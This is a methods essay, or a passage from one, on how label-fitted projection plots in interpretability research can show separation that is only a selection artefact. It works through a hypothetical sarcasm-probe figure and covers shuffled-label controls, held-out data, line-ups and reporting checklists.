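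- which points the researcher used to fit the axis, and which to choose among axes
- the gap that the same procedure gives with shuffled labels

For a difference-of-means plot, the reader can use the number of points per class and the effective dimension to check whether the gap between classes is larger than random labels would produce. With 30 points per class and an effective dimension of 60, random labels should give a gap of √(2 × 60/30), or 2 standard deviations. For LDA, the expected gap depends on the total number of dimensions instead, so the caption should report both that number and the effective dimension.

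Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend putting this kind of information in the figure panel, or at least in the legend. They also reverse the usual burden of proof by having authors ask how they can be sure that selection did not bias the result, because a bias can be present even when nobody can see how it arose. Running the whole analysis on random data can expose a bias, but finding none does not show that the analysis is sound.

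### Marking a biased gap

For results that remain biased, Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed "circularity indicators", marks on every comparison that the selection has distorted. They demonstrated these on bar graphs from one of Kriegeskorte's own papers. Red marks showed which differences between bars were related to the criterion used to choose the brain region. Two panels needed no marks because separate experiments had defined their regions.

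They meant the marks only for results that are not central to a paper's conclusions. Authors who use the marks also have to show that every unmarked comparison is unbiased.

In a plot of a projection fitted to labels, the mark belongs on the gap between the classes used to fit it. If the horizontal axis is a difference of means and the vertical axis is a principal component chosen without labels, only the horizontal gap needs a mark.

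A figure should also mark comparisons with a third class, even if that class wasn't used in the fit. Suppose classes A and B are random halves of one set of sentences, and the fitted axis puts them 1.4 standard deviations apart. New sentences from the same source will land about halfway between them, 0.7 standard deviations from each. If a researcher labeled the three groups "true", "false" and "uncertain", the plot would seem to show that the network places uncertain statements between true and false ones.

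### One figure, redrawn

Suppose a researcher collects 50 sarcastic and 50 sincere remarks, five of each kind from each of ten writers, and runs them through Llama-3.1-8B. At each of the 32 layers, the researcher fits a difference-of-means direction and measures the gap between the two groups along it, using the same remarks. The gap is largest at layer 19, so the researcher publishes a figure of that layer with the caption "The model has learned to recognise sarcasm by layer 19."

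To estimate how much evidence this figure provides, we assume that the effective dimension is 50 at every layer, that the 32 layers behave like eight independent ones, and that the remarks are independent. We then compare a case where the labels are unrelated to the activations at every layer with one where the true class means are 1.5 standard deviations apart at every layer.

If there is no effect, the gap is typically 1.4 in a single layer and 1.6 in the best layer. If the effect is real, the gap in the best layer is about 2.3. Both best-layer plots show two overlapping clouds with a clear shift between them, and most readers would accept either as a separation.

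The redrawn figure has four panels.

1. The main panel shows 100 new remarks from ten other writers, projected onto the original axis at layer 19.
2. A histogram shows the best-of-32 gap for 1,000 shuffles of the original labels, with a line at the gap for the real labels. The researcher shuffles labels within each writer, because every writer supplied five remarks of each class.
3. A third panel compares the AUROC on the new remarks with the AUROC for 20 copies of the network with random weights and for a word-count classifier.
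4. The last panel shows how often the model takes sarcasm literally on 200 further prompts, before and after the researcher removes the direction. It also shows the result of removing directions fitted to shuffled labels, with edits of the same size.

| What the reader sees | If the effect is absent | If the effect is real |
|---|---|---|
| Original figure | Gap 1.6, AUROC 0.87 | Gap 2.3, AUROC 0.95 |
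| New remarks | Gap near 0 (±0.4), AUROC near 0.50 | Gap near 1.1 (±0.4), AUROC near 0.78 |
| Shuffled labels, refitted | Average 1.6, and the real labels fall among them | Average 1.6, 95% below 1.8, and the real labels lie far above |
| Untrained copies and word counts | At least one does as well as the trained network | The trained network beats all of them |
| Intervention | No more change than with shuffled-label directions | Clearly more change |

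"Absent" means something different in the last two rows. The classes may well separate on new remarks because sarcastic people use certain words, and then the untrained copies and the word counts could match the trained network. A word-count classifier may also do badly just because the 100 remarks it was fitted to contain so few words, so the researcher should fit it to more if they exist. In the intervention panel, a change of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance if the model takes half the prompts literally and its answers before and after are independent.

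If the effect is real and the researcher has made only the first two panels, the caption could read:

> The figure shows 50 sarcastic and 50 sincere remarks by ten writers, projected onto a difference-of-means axis in Llama-3.1-8B. We fitted the axis and chose layer 19, the best of 32, using 100 other remarks by ten other writers (4,096 dimensions, effective dimension 50). The gap between the classes is 1.1 standard deviations on the remarks shown (95% interval 0.7 to 1.5). It is 2.3 on the remarks used for fitting, where shuffled labels give an average gap of 1.6.

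This caption no longer includes the claim that the model has learned to recognise sarcasm. The researcher could restore that claim if the third panel supported it, though testing remarks from other sources would still be wise. The caption also doesn't give 1.1 as the distance between the classes, because the fitted axis is imperfect and the true distance is 1.5.

If the effect is absent, the new remarks will overlap almost completely. The researcher can drop the original figure, or keep it as an illustration and say that a projection fitted to shuffled labels separates the groups just as well.

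### Hiding the plot among random ones

Readers can also judge a plot by eye if they can compare it with plots of data that have no effect. Wickham, Cook and colleagues describe two ways to do this in *Graphical inference for infovis*. In a "line-up", an observer tries to pick out the real plot from among the no-effect plots. In a "Rorschach", the observer sees only no-effect plots and so learns how much structure chance produces.

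Cook (2015), in *Data Visualization*, applies a line-up to a published LDA plot of gene activity in the brains of 48 wasps, with 40 measurements per wasp. The wasps came from four groups of 12, such as queens and workers, and the groups looked well separated. Cook placed the plot among 19 others, each made by shuffling the group labels and refitting LDA, and found it no different from the rest. The formulas predict that with so few wasps, random labels will typically put two groups about eight standard deviations apart in the space of LDA's three axes. The plot shows two of those axes.

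Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2015) say in *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* that the original paper "erroneously found real separation". Amy Toth, the first author of the original paper, also co-wrote the reanalysis.

One observer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot by luck, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. If two of three independent observers pick it, the p-value is 0.007. Wickham's *Tools for Graphical Inference* provides free software that generates the data for such plots, but the researcher must still refit the projection to the shuffled labels for every panel.

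Majumder, Hofmann and Cook tested line-ups on fairly simple regression problems in 2013. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) recounts that they found observers could detect the effect of a single predictor about as well as a *t*-test, but considered visual tests generally unnecessary when a conventional test exists. The histogram in the redrawn figure is therefore better than a line-up for showing the gap between two classes. A line-up is more useful for shapes that are hard to reduce to one number, such as a triangle of three concepts or a ring of weekdays.

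### How does this compare with published guidance?

Neuroscientists have written the most detailed advice on claims about new data. Makin and Orban de Xivry tell reviewers to watch for implausibly large effects, to ask why the selection could not have influenced the result, and to request a simulation showing that noise alone would not produce it. The last two checks work equally well for a network's activations. The first is less useful there because a network can separate two classes perfectly, so a very large effect may be real.

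Guidance within interpretability focuses more on causation. Lin and Liu propose that every paper making a causal claim should state its strategy for establishing causation, list the assumptions behind that strategy, test or stress at least one of them, and explain what changes if they fail. None of these requirements is about figures, but meeting them would reveal when a causal claim lacks an intervention to support it.

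Eftekharizadeh adds rules about the order of work. A hash of each item's identity assigns it to a development, selection or test set, so the researcher cannot move awkward items between sets. The researcher fixes where to intervene before seeing whether any intervention works there, and analyses each test set once. These rules would allow layer 19 in the invented figure, as long as the researcher did not switch to layer 22 after a disappointing intervention.

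*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives example guidelines that include testing on held-out distributions, running the method on random models and scrambled labels, and following probes with interventions. These guidelines are deliberately general. The paper mainly proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications and objections and gradually turn the guidelines into more specific rules.

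Software can enforce some of this. In TACET, the language Abuah designed, a researcher who selects examples by a property fixed in advance, such as who wrote them, can still run a confirmatory test. A researcher who selects by outcome, for example by keeping the remarks that a probe classified correctly, can never run one on the resulting sample. This rule applies whether or not the researcher meant to cherry-pick. But TACET does not adjust the p-value for the selection, and it relies on the researcher to declare correctly how the data are grouped.

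### How often do papers plot held-out points?

Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability papers plot held-out points, so we don't know how common the problem is. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the field still lacked standard evaluation protocols and that papers often reported results on carefully selected examples, but they did not count figures.

The closest audit is by Lin and Liu, who read ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The same was true of 30 papers that two people coded mainly from their abstracts. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the result does not show how common the omission is.

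Researchers have counted how often papers follow other practices. Abuah cites a survey of 180 experimental papers on language processing, of which 63 checked statistical significance and 36 used a correct test. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found candidates by keyword search, then checked 237 papers by reading them. It estimates that 0.7 per cent of papers on explainable AI contain evidence from a human evaluation.

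A keyword search would not identify which papers plot the same points used to fit the projection, because a paper can report held-out accuracy in the text and still plot those points. Someone would have to read the captions and methods, which may not give enough detail, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues found with some brain-imaging papers. If captions specified whether the plotted points were used for fitting, that would also make an audit possible.

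### Objections

Some researchers worry that standards of this kind would discourage exploration. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from the framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Makin and Orban de Xivry also accept exploratory work if authors label it as such, and say that it can justify further research but not strong conclusions. Under a graded standard, researchers can still fit and plot anything, and need to include only a sentence about the axes unless their claim goes beyond the points shown. TACET works similarly, since only claims use up the error budget and researchers can freely record descriptions of the data.

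A large sample can make the artefact negligible but does not guarantee it, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues insist that authors show the distortion is negligible in the case at hand. For a difference-of-means plot with 5,000 independent sentences per class and an effective dimension of 50, random labels give a gap of only 0.14 standard deviations, so reporting that number could replace the shuffled-label panel. With the same sentences and random labels, LDA on all 4,096 dimensions would give a gap of 1.7 standard deviations. A difference of means would also give a gap of 1.7 if the sentences came from only 20 randomly labelled templates and scores within a template had a correlation of 0.3. Even a very large sample cannot rule out that the gap reflects a difference in wording between the classes, or show that the network uses the direction.

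Extra panels take up space, but most of the redesign replaces existing material. The new remarks can replace the fitted ones, and the shuffled-label result fits in half a sentence. Most of the checks also take little computing time. A thousand shuffles at each of 32 layers need 32,000 fits. Each fit requires averaging about 400,000 stored numbers, and a laptop can do them all in under a minute. The random-weight copies need about 4,000 short runs of the network. Only the intervention is a substantial new experiment, and a researcher who makes no claim about what the network uses can leave it out.

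The objection that people can satisfy a checklist without care is harder to answer. Lan and colleagues warn that passing one can give a "false sense of rigor", and Lin and Liu expect some authors to write boilerplate. Biology has had a reporting standard for gene-activity experiments since 2001, and Lan and colleagues hold it up as a model, but the misleading wasp plot still appeared nine years later.

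Checking the work itself can reveal problems that filling out a form does not. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated system that examined 30 pieces of interpretability research by running their code as well as reading the text. It found 51 issues that human reviewers had missed. The system followed a checklist to keep its results comparable, but the researchers noticed that it could find more issues without one.

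A checklist can at least include a place to report what is missing. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) sets out four requirements for studies that compare probes, such as choosing each probe by the same score that the paper reports. It then applies them to its own study in a table that lists what the researchers did for each requirement and what limits remain. In one entry, the researchers report that they had not established how often their full decision rule would detect a real effect.
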